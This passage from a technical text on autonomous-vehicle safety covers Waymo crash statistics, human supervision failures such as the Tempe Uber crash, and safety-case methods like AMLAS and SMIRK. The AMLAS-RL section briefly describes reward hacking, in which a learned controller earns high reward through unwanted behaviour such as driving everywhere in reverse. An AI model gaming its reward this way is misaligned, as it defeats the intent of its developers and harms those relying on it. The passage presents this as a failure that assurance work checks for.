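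Part of the explanation is that the 35 percent includes minor crashes. The gap narrows if both comparisons cover only crashes with injuries:

| Injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |

The two human benchmarks differ by a factor of five. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of area. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time. Waymo's choice is better suited to estimating how people would have driven the same trips, so the 35 percent probably understates Waymo's advantage. But Waymo's benchmark depends more on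 a statistical adjustment.

Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may also reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The human data are consistent with this, since more than half of the crashes recorded in the San Francisco region involved an injury, compared with 43 percent in Los Angeles and 29 percent in Phoenix. If police in the region record fewer minor crashes, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

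### Deaths and freeways

None of the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied was fatal. Human drivers in their data had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, which would come to about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time.

The 271.3 million miles to June 2026 are more informative, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It counts them among its three crashes with serious injury or death, except any for which it hasn't obtained a police report. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo's rate would be significantly lower by a one-sided 95 percent test if it had none or one, but not if it had two or three. The human benchmark is also approximate, since it comes from a different period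 and a different mix of streets. Waymo says it has too few miles to establish a difference in deaths. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't prove one, because the crashes that kill people may differ from those that injure them.

Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them during the period Teoh and colleagues studied, and Waymo leaves them out of its own comparison because it has driven too few freeway miles. A low injury rate on city streets therefore doesn't show that the cars are safe on freeways, where they have repeatedly entered closed lanes.

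### What a software update does to old evidence

Waymo's totals combine miles from many versions of its software. That is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but passengers ride with the latest version, and strictly speaking, each new version starts with zero miles.

Waymo accumulated about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly four million a week. At that pace, it could learn the following about a new release:

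| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Time to detect a release as dangerous as human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | About a week, with some 15 crashes instead of the usual 3 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | About four weeks, if a clean record is the test |
| Death | 0.022 | About eight months, if a clean record is the test |

A company that updates its software every few weeks could therefore replace a version long before it had any useful evidence about deaths. A small fleet would need much longer for every row. Some failures don't appear in crash statistics. For example, the August 2025 release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses led to no known collisions.

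Insurers face a similar problem when they set a price for a new city or a new version. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a possible jump in risk. His model combines the group's own record with the average of comparable groups. In its simplest form, the weight on the group's own record is

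$$Z = \frac{N\tau^2}{N\tau^2 + 1}$$

where N is the number of crashes in the group and τ measures how much crash rates usually differ between groups. If rates typically differ by about 20 percent, τ is 0.2. A version with 25 crashes then gets a weight of one half, and a version with two crashes gets about 7 percent, so the estimate for it comes almost entirely from other versions. This works well if updates usually change little, but it will hide a release that is unusually bad until enough crashes have happened. Developers therefore have to test each release before it reaches the road, particularly in situations that earlier versions handled well.

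### Operators that publish no mileage

Federal rules require operators of automated vehicles to report crashes but not the distance they drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo published its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including those with a supervisor on board. Ten crashes would be about a quarter of the human rate if Zoox's cars had driven ten million miles, but more than twice the human rate if they had driven one million. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell which rate is closer to the truth.

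Jang compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. Across all operators, a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes involved a single vehicle or a turn across another car's path. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the figure was 14, but the interval ran from 0 to 45 because there were so few cases.

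These proportions don't measure how often the cars crash. A fleet could rarely hit the car in front and still have too many collisions overall. A fleet that brakes hard without reason will also be hit from behind more often, which makes its ratio look better. Waymo's record can't replace the missing mileage data, because other companies' cars have different software, sensors and operating domains. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised driving.

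## People as supervisors, partners and bystanders

When a learned component fails too often, or nobody can show that it fails rarely enough, developers often assign a person to watch it as a backup. People tend to become worse supervisors as the automation improves, because they have less to do and less reason to expect trouble. A calculation that treats the supervisor's reliability as fixed leaves out this decline. For example, if an automated car makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours and its driver corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, such a calculation gives one crash in 10,000 hours.

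### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained this problem with examples mainly from process plants. She begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

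Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Manual skills and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use, so someone who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also needs a current picture of the process, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to build one. A person who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that picture. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

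Monitoring an automated system is also hard. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on something that rarely changes. An alarm can signal a problem, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the person can't check each decision.

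That last point applies less to driving. A person is often better than a learned detector at recognising an odd object in the road, so a driver can be a competent judge of the car's mistakes. The difficulty is noticing them in time. If λ is the rate at which the automation makes dangerous mistakes and m the share that the supervisor fails to correct, then

$$\text{crash rate} = \lambda \times m(\lambda)$$

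Suppose a software update reduces a car's dangerous mistakes from one every 10 hours to one every 100, but the driver, who now sees far fewer of them, fails to catch 20 percent instead of 2 percent. The car still crashes once every 500 hours, as it did before the update.

### Complacency, lost skill, mode confusion and trust

| Problem | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Monitoring too little, usually because the automation seldom fails | A driver starts reading messages after weeks without a mistake |
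| Loss of skill | Getting worse at a task through lack of practice | A driver brakes clumsily after a year of letting the car do it |
| Mode confusion | Being wrong about which functions are active | A driver nudges the wheel, which switches off the steering, and doesn't notice |
| Too much trust | Expecting the automation to handle things it can't | A driver waits for the car to brake for an object it doesn't detect |
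| Too little trust | Rejecting automation that would help | A driver turns off emergency braking after a false alarm |

*Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* identifies mode confusion and wrong beliefs about a system's abilities as common problems with partial automation. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as neglecting it when it would help. They also described abuse, in which designers or managers automate a function without considering how this will affect the people who work with it.

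People's trust in an automated system can change quickly, for reasons that have little to do with its average reliability. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla driver said the car suddenly braked from 80 mph to about 40 on an interstate in perfect weather. The driver then stopped using the automation for about a month. Other drivers were warned to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there. False warnings like these can lead to alarm fatigue, as false alarms can in an industrial plant.

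### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

Car makers usually try to keep drivers engaged by checking their eyes or hands. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether that is enough in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed two of the experiments in more detail. In those two, 76 people followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. The "automation" was a safety driver in the back seat, which made it almost perfectly reliable. The researchers told the participants that the system had limits, gave examples such as objects in the lane, and reminded them to look ahead if their attention wandered.

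Then the car in front swerved, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object although they were looking at it (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 19 to 39 percent).

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 |
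| Inflatable car in the lane | 30 | 8 |
| Garbage bag in the lane | 46 | 13 |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

Holding the wheel made no clear difference to whether drivers crashed. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked. Most said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They had seen the obstacle but hadn't understood that they had to avoid it themselves, so a camera tracking their eyes would not have detected the problem.

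The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm on a test track. A garbage bag is also fairly harmless, but that can't explain the result because drivers hit the car just as often. Pipkorn and colleagues measured trust only after the event, so the outcome may have influenced participants' answers. They also point out that keeping hands on the wheel might help more when the car steers wrongly, because a driver may correct a sudden pull by reflex.

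A driving simulator study of 48 people, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), found a similar lack of anticipation. Each person drove through a city by day and by night, with and without automation. The hazards included a pedestrian who walked towards the kerb and then either stopped or stepped into the road. Most people reacted before the situation became dangerous when driving manually, but more often waited until it was dangerous when using automation. They knew that the system couldn't respond to any hazard, so misplaced trust is an unlikely explanation. However, the instructions also told them to keep the automation on as much as possible, which may have discouraged early braking.

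### How long a takeover takes

When a Level 3 car signals the driver to take over, the driver needs time to respond. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of this takeover time in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the signal used sound or vibration rather than being only visual. They were slower when holding a device or looking at something unrelated to driving. Age had no consistent effect. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, another review, found that silent failures, in which the car gives no warning, also affect takeover time.

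Average takeover times can make a system look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. Suppose a car gives its driver seven seconds to take over, and takeover times follow a lognormal distribution whose standard deviation is half the mean. If the mean is three seconds, about 2 percent of drivers will be too slow. If it is six seconds, about 29 percent will be. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that individual drivers can take much longer than the average and that collisions come from these outliers. They also note that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. A driver who took the wheel after two seconds and swerved into the next lane would count as fast.

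### Partial automation on public roads

Supervised automation should reduce insurance claims if it makes driving safer. In 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation. They found benefits from crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, but no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented further crashes.

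This kind of study can miss a small effect, because insurance records show whether a car has a feature, not whether it was on. If drivers use the feature for a tenth of their miles and have 20 percent fewer crashes during those miles, their total falls by only 2 percent. So the results don't support claims that partial automation has a large benefit, though they don't prove that it has none. IIHS also rated the safeguards against misuse in 14 such systems in 2024, 11 as poor and only one as acceptable.

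NHTSA's largest investigation of driver supervision concerned Tesla's Autopilot, which checked drivers' attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen these checks. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after analysing 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, which is consistent with mode confusion. NHTSA concluded that the checks had been too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. It then opened a query into whether the recall had been sufficient, partly because updated cars had crashed.

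These numbers show that drivers often failed to act on hazards they had time to avoid, but they don't give a crash rate because they don't include the miles driven with Autopilot on. In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into Teslas that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes under Full Self-Driving, a more capable feature that still requires supervision. The investigation covered about 2.9 million cars, and this time NHTSA also asked whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

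### The crash in Tempe

The Uber car was a Volvo with a developmental automated driving system and one trained operator in the driver's seat. On the evening of 18 March 2018, it was on its second lap of a test route when Elaine Herzberg began pushing her bicycle across a street with no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the collision.

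| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her about 107 metres away and the system labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
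| 2.6 | The label changes to bicycle, and the system soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The label changes back to unknown object, and the car plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The label changes to bicycle again, now in the car's path, and the system suppresses hard braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
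| 0.02 | The system disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits her at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software could have tracked her path without classifying her. But whenever her label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, until she was almost in front of the car, it kept predicting that she would stay out of the way.

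The system's response to an emergency then depended entirely on the operator. Uber had worried that false detections would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but no alert told her to do so. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would sound an alert and slow gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact.

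Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's radar and the Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a separate track test also found that the standard car would avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

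The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. NTSB calculated that she looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving system, but its records show no interaction at that time. Investigators found that the street lighting was good enough to see the pedestrian. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

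This was an extreme lapse, since watching a programme broke a clear company rule. But supervision at Uber was weak more generally. In the ten or eleven months before the crash, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though managers rarely reviewed the camera recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also gone from two operators per car to one, who had to watch the road, record unusual events on the tablet and be ready to take over.

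The operator had completed this route 73 times, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Bainbridge argues that long experience without an accident is a danger. The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and noted that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Taking away the phone would have helped but wouldn't have removed the problem. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that minds wander during monotonous supervision even without a distraction.

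When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, limited the speed to 25 mph, and used a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped discarding earlier positions and removed the one-second delay. The second operator and lower speed made supervision easier, and the braking and software changes made the car less dependent on it.

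### Avride's safety monitors

Professional monitors still miss failures. In 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride, which operates robotaxis with Uber, after 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas. According to Jones's *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, all the cars were driving themselves under human supervision. The cars changed lanes improperly, responded badly to other vehicles and hit stationary objects, including a dumpster. In December 2025, one hit the door of a parked truck, causing a minor injury. The records mention the monitor trying to intervene in only one of the 16 crashes.

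The list leaves out any crash that a monitor prevented, so it doesn't show that monitors prevent only one crash in 16. Other drivers turned into some of the cars, which may have left the monitors little time to react. To judge the monitors, NHTSA would need to know how often they prevented a crash, how much warning they had in the cases they missed and how many miles the cars had driven. The crashes do show that putting a trained person on board isn't enough to stop a car from hitting large, stationary objects.

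Intervening can also go wrong. In a crash before the fatal one, an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. Operators who intervene whenever they are in doubt will cause some crashes like this, but if they wait to see whether the car responds correctly, they may have too little time left to act.

### Remote assistance

A driverless car's supervisor may be in another state. With remote assistance, a worker answers questions or suggests a route while the car continues to steer and brake. With remote driving, the worker operates the controls, so a delayed image or a lost connection can immediately cause a crash. Assistance is safer in this respect, provided the car can stay safe while it waits for a response. A car can usually wait safely when stopped at a blocked junction, but it cannot when approaching a closed lane at 65 mph.

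One worker can help many cars because most cars need help only occasionally. If 1,000 cars each need help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the requests fully occupy about eight workers. The company needs a few more to keep waiting times short. But if something unusual makes every car need help once every five minutes, the company needs at least 100 workers.

Cars that share software tend to need help at the same time, so a company can't reliably use average demand to decide how many remote workers it needs. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first. The company said the sudden increase in requests created a backlog, and delayed answers added to the congestion.

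A remote worker can also introduce an error. In Austin, a stopped Waymo car drove past a school bus because a worker gave it a wrong answer. Asking a second worker would prevent some of these mistakes, but both workers would be looking at the same images and could misread them in the same way. A better safeguard is for the car to stay stopped whenever its own sensors suggest an extended stop arm, whatever the worker answers. If the sensors are wrong, the car is delayed, which is much less serious than driving past children who are getting on a bus.

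### Working beside robots

A worker beside a robot arm has to predict its movements as well as supervise it. Conventional industrial arms repeat the same path thousands of times, so the people around them learn where it is safe to stand. A learned controller may choose a different path for each object, which makes past experience less useful for predicting the next movement. An arm that moves at a steady speed and signals before it changes direction is easier to predict, but workers still need protection when they predict wrongly.

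A stationary robot arm may have no power, or it may be waiting for a sensor to detect the next part. If a worker thinks the arm is off and reaches in to clear a jam, their hand may trigger the sensor and start the arm. Mistaking one state for the other is called mode confusion, and a better display only partly solves it. Factories require workers to cut the power and lock the switch before reaching in, which makes the arm safe even if they misjudged its state. Factories also place restart buttons outside the danger area, where the person pressing one can see that nobody is still inside.

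### Pedestrians, police and firefighters

Bystanders have no training and haven't agreed to supervise a machine, but their safety can depend on predicting what it will do. In Tempe, the pedestrian looked towards the car about a second before it hit her. The NTSB couldn't determine whether she had failed to see it earlier, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake. It also found that drugs may have impaired her judgement.

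A pedestrian facing a driverless car has to judge from its movement whether it will stop. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop, while one that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16. Both may stop in time, but a person watching the second car sees no sign of slowing until it is just over a second away. That person may jump back into a cycle lane or run forward into other traffic. Braking early is a useful signal even when the car could brake later and still stop in time. Developers can add lights or displays, but people first have to learn what they mean, and a display that appears to tell one pedestrian to cross may mislead another.

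Police officers and firefighters have to know whether a driverless car recognises their signals, whether it might start moving and how they can immobilise it. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained of dozens of cases in which driverless cars had interfered with emergency work. An officer can normally tell a driver to back up, but may have to reach a remote worker to get a driverless car moved. In March 2018, shortly before the Tempe crash, Arizona ordered developers and state agencies to teach emergency workers how to deal with automated vehicles.

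Training firefighters to disable self-driving cars is of limited use when each company has its own procedure. A firefighter at a burning building shouldn't have to remember which company's cars are disabled with a door handle and which require a phone call. The cars must also respond to people with no training, such as a neighbour directing traffic around an accident. Slowing down or stopping is usually the safest response to an unclear gesture, but it can make things worse if the car is blocking a fire engine.

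### When supervision works

Whether a person can help during a failure depends largely on how much time there is. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown whenever shutting down is simple and cheap. If a failure develops over several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening and respond. If it develops within seconds, the protection has to be automatic, and she argues that nobody should build the system if automatic protection is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures in between, operators can learn a few responses so thoroughly that they need little thought.

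People who supervise automation also need a clear signal when they must take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a 2022 crash in which a car using partial automation drove into an engineering vehicle at a construction site without issuing a warning. Bainbridge notes that automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as when a controller keeps opening a valve to make up for a leak. By the time the operator notices, the valve may be fully open and unable to compensate further. Automation should therefore report how much it is compensating.

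Practice has to include taking over from the machine, because even someone who has driven for 20 years may never have taken control from a car that was about to hit something. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or, if that isn't possible, train on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways of diagnosing a problem. Operators will miss things if they have too many tasks and stop paying attention if they have almost nothing to do.

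| Supervisor | Time to act | Signal | Practice | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic checking a bearing forecast | Days | A specific warning | Regular inspections | Manageable if false alarms are rare |
| Driver in Victor and colleagues' experiment | About 3 seconds | None from the car | Ordinary driving, but no takeovers | Very low for half an hour |
| Uber's operator in Tempe | 2 to 4 seconds if attentive | A sound 0.2 seconds before impact | Three weeks of training, with emergencies on a closed course | Low, with an added recording task |
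| Remote worker helping a stopped car | Often a minute or more | A specific question | Many similar requests | Manageable until many cars ask at once |

The mechanic's situation meets all of these conditions, and the remote worker's usually does. A driver supervising a car at speed has only seconds to act and often gets no signal to do so. Supervision is therefore weakest in the situation where developers of partial automation most rely on it.

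A developer who wants to count a human supervisor as a safeguard can measure how often people miss a failure. By the rule of three, showing that they miss fewer than one in 100 takes about 300 staged failures without a miss. The failures have to come without warning, after long periods without problems. Each person should face only one, because a driver who has just experienced a failure will watch more closely for the next. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, 21 of 76 drivers missed the failure, which rules out a miss rate close to one in 100.

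## Safety cases, standards and approval

A developer who wants to put a pedestrian detector in a car may have a miss rate from a test set, a monitor that can apply the brakes, and a study of how drivers react when the detector fails. Someone still has to show how these fit together and what they don't cover, and developers increasingly do this in a safety case. The industry and the country determine who reads the case and whether anyone has to approve it before the car drives.

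### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that the detector meets its safety requirements on the roads where the car will drive. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones until test results or other evidence can support each one, and writes down the assumptions. Many safety engineers draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions.

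AMLAS, from the University of York, is the best-developed method for making a safety case for learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each with a template of claims to fill in. The method mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before use. It assumes that the safety requirements for the whole machine are already set and correct.

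A companion method called SACE covers the whole machine. McDermid and colleagues explain the need for it using the example of a humanoid robot that might work in a factory or a retirement home. The hardware could be identical, but the hazards differ, so a safety case for one setting doesn't carry over to the other.

### A case for a pedestrian detector

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking feature that exists only in a simulator, and published the complete safety case with the software and data. When the radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks whether the camera shows a pedestrian there. If so, the car brakes as hard as it can. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.

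The operating domain is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed all 34 of the documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector's requirements cover its part in the car's hazards | A hazard analysis that found missed pedestrians and needless braking |
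| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets capture those requirements | Targets for misses, false detections and position, which engineers from several organisations inspected |
| 3. Data | The images suit the targets | Checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
| 4. Training | The team developed the model soundly | A development log and tests on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the targets on images its developers never used | Tests on 208,884 images by engineers who hadn't built it |
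| 6. Deployment | The detector still meets its requirements inside the car | 38 simulated scenarios, repeated with small random changes, and a log of known errors |

In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rate needless braking as somewhat less severe, but the driver cannot counteract it. In a driverless car, no driver could brake for a missed pedestrian, so the same detector would need a new analysis and probably stricter targets.

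SMIRK's pedestrian detector must miss pedestrians within 50 metres in no more than 7 percent of images, and produce false detections within 80 metres in no more than 0.1 percent. On the verification images, the pedestrian detector alone had a miss rate of 0.18 percent, but its false detection rate was 0.21 percent, over the limit. Adding the anomaly detector reduced the false detection rate to 0.015 percent. The verification team concluded that the system met every requirement.

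### Where the argument is weakest

The weakest part of SMIRK's safety case is the step from "don't hit people" to a set of percentages, and all the later evidence depends on it. One target requires the detector to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 percent accuracy. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in simulation that it worked for SMIRK. Nobody can calculate a number of injuries from it. Pai's requirement for the airport sign detector, by contrast, started from a tolerable number of failures per taxi operation.

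The percentages also hide who the system misses. The anomaly detector removed 307 false detections but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 images to 2,927, or 3.2 percent. That is still under the 7 percent limit. But the published tables show that nearly all the additional misses were of men:

| Simulated pedestrians | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the anomaly detector | Final miss rate |
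|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 54 images | 2,600 images | 3.8% |
| Women | 74 images | 87 images | 0.13% |

The simulator has only a few male figures, so the anomaly detector may have rejected one of them because of his clothes. On a real road, it would then miss everyone who dresses like him. SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object for as long as it tracks that object, even if later images look normal, so one wrong rejection can make it keep missing the same person.

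The safety case by Borg and colleagues gives two different limits for repeated misses. The written requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3 percent. The complete system scored 2.3 percent, which meets the limit in the table but exceeds the one in the written requirement.

In 50 runs of the driving scenarios, including repeats, SMIRK recognised every pedestrian in the first possible image. Even if these runs were a random sample of the domain, 50 successes would only show that the failure rate is below about 6 percent.

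Two of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios nevertheless ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² would have slowed the car by more than 3 m/s, even with a half-second delay before the brakes took effect, so something other than recognition probably delayed the braking. The collision doesn't count against the detector, because the requirement is only to start braking when a collision is imminent. A safety case for the component can therefore succeed even if the car hits someone, so the whole car needs a safety case too.

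All the evidence also comes from a simulator. AMLAS includes a claim that the test platform represents the real one well enough, but Hawkins and colleagues leave the developer to support it. Borg and colleagues consider the negative examples especially limited. SMIRK's training examples of non-pedestrians were largely simple shapes such as cones and spheres, so the fact that it never braked for a pyramid is little evidence of how it would respond to dogs, signposts or blowing plastic.

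### When the component learns by acting

A model trained by reinforcement learning creates its own data as it acts, so developers can't collect and check a fixed set of examples in advance. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents an extension called AMLAS-RL, which replaces the three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. Developers have to justify the simulator as a source of data, including whether it reproduces the machine's movements and covers its surroundings. They also look for reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load.

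Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10 percent of missions. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached its goal 60.2 percent of the time, spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle 7.6 percent of the time. A separate team then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6 percent and time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues recommend revising the plans.

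The targeted trials were the most useful part of the exercise, because the general tests had made the vehicle look acceptable. Even those results were limited evidence. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2 percent is compatible with a true rate of 57 or 63 percent. Missions can also average 15.9 steps even if some take 20 or more.

### What each road standard adds

| Standard | What it covers | Example in a car that brakes for pedestrians |
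|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from faults | A memory error makes the software drop a detection |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a fault, including from foreseeable misuse | A working detector misses someone in low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The development and use of AI components | The training images include too few people in wheelchairs |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a driverless product | The maker has no argument for what happens when a remote worker gives a wrong answer |

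ISO 21448 divides the dangerous scenarios a car may face into known and unknown ones. Engineers test whether the car copes with the known scenarios, then search for unknown ones, for example by driving in varied conditions, and add any they find to the known list. They stop when they judge the remaining risk small enough. The standard doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so a sticker designed to fool the car's detector needs a separate security analysis.

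ISO/PAS 8800, published in late 2024, applies the same concerns to the data, training and monitoring of a learned component. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, centers on the safety case. It lists topics the case must address and common mistakes to look for, and it requires an independent assessment. It does not set a crash rate that the product must meet.

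These standards largely specify what developers should argue about and leave them to decide how much evidence is enough, so a statement that a car "complies with" one is much less informative than the safety case behind it. TR 5469 leaves a similar gap in what counts as enough evidence. McDermid and colleagues make a related criticism of general guidelines for autonomous systems, which they say usually lack objective criteria for compliance.

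### Aviation: agreement before use

According to the National Academies, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally takes part from an early stage of development, while NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, more often comes in near the end. Early involvement lets the authority reject a weak requirement before the developer has built a product around it.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, sorts uses of AI by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) describes four levels:

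| Level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | A program that sorts archived sensor data |
| 1 | Assists a person | A system that suggests a radio frequency to the pilot |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | An uncrewed aircraft that chooses its own landing site |

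These levels don't correspond to the SAE driving levels. EASA's Level 3, unlike SAE's, includes operations in which no person is present at all.

EASA wants more evidence as the safety risk rises and as people rely more on the output. An AI tool may not need its own approval if an engineer fully and independently checks everything it produces, but it does if a safety-related decision relies on unchecked output. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and expects applicants to show that the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. A driver who gets no warning and has three seconds to react would be a poor safeguard by that test.

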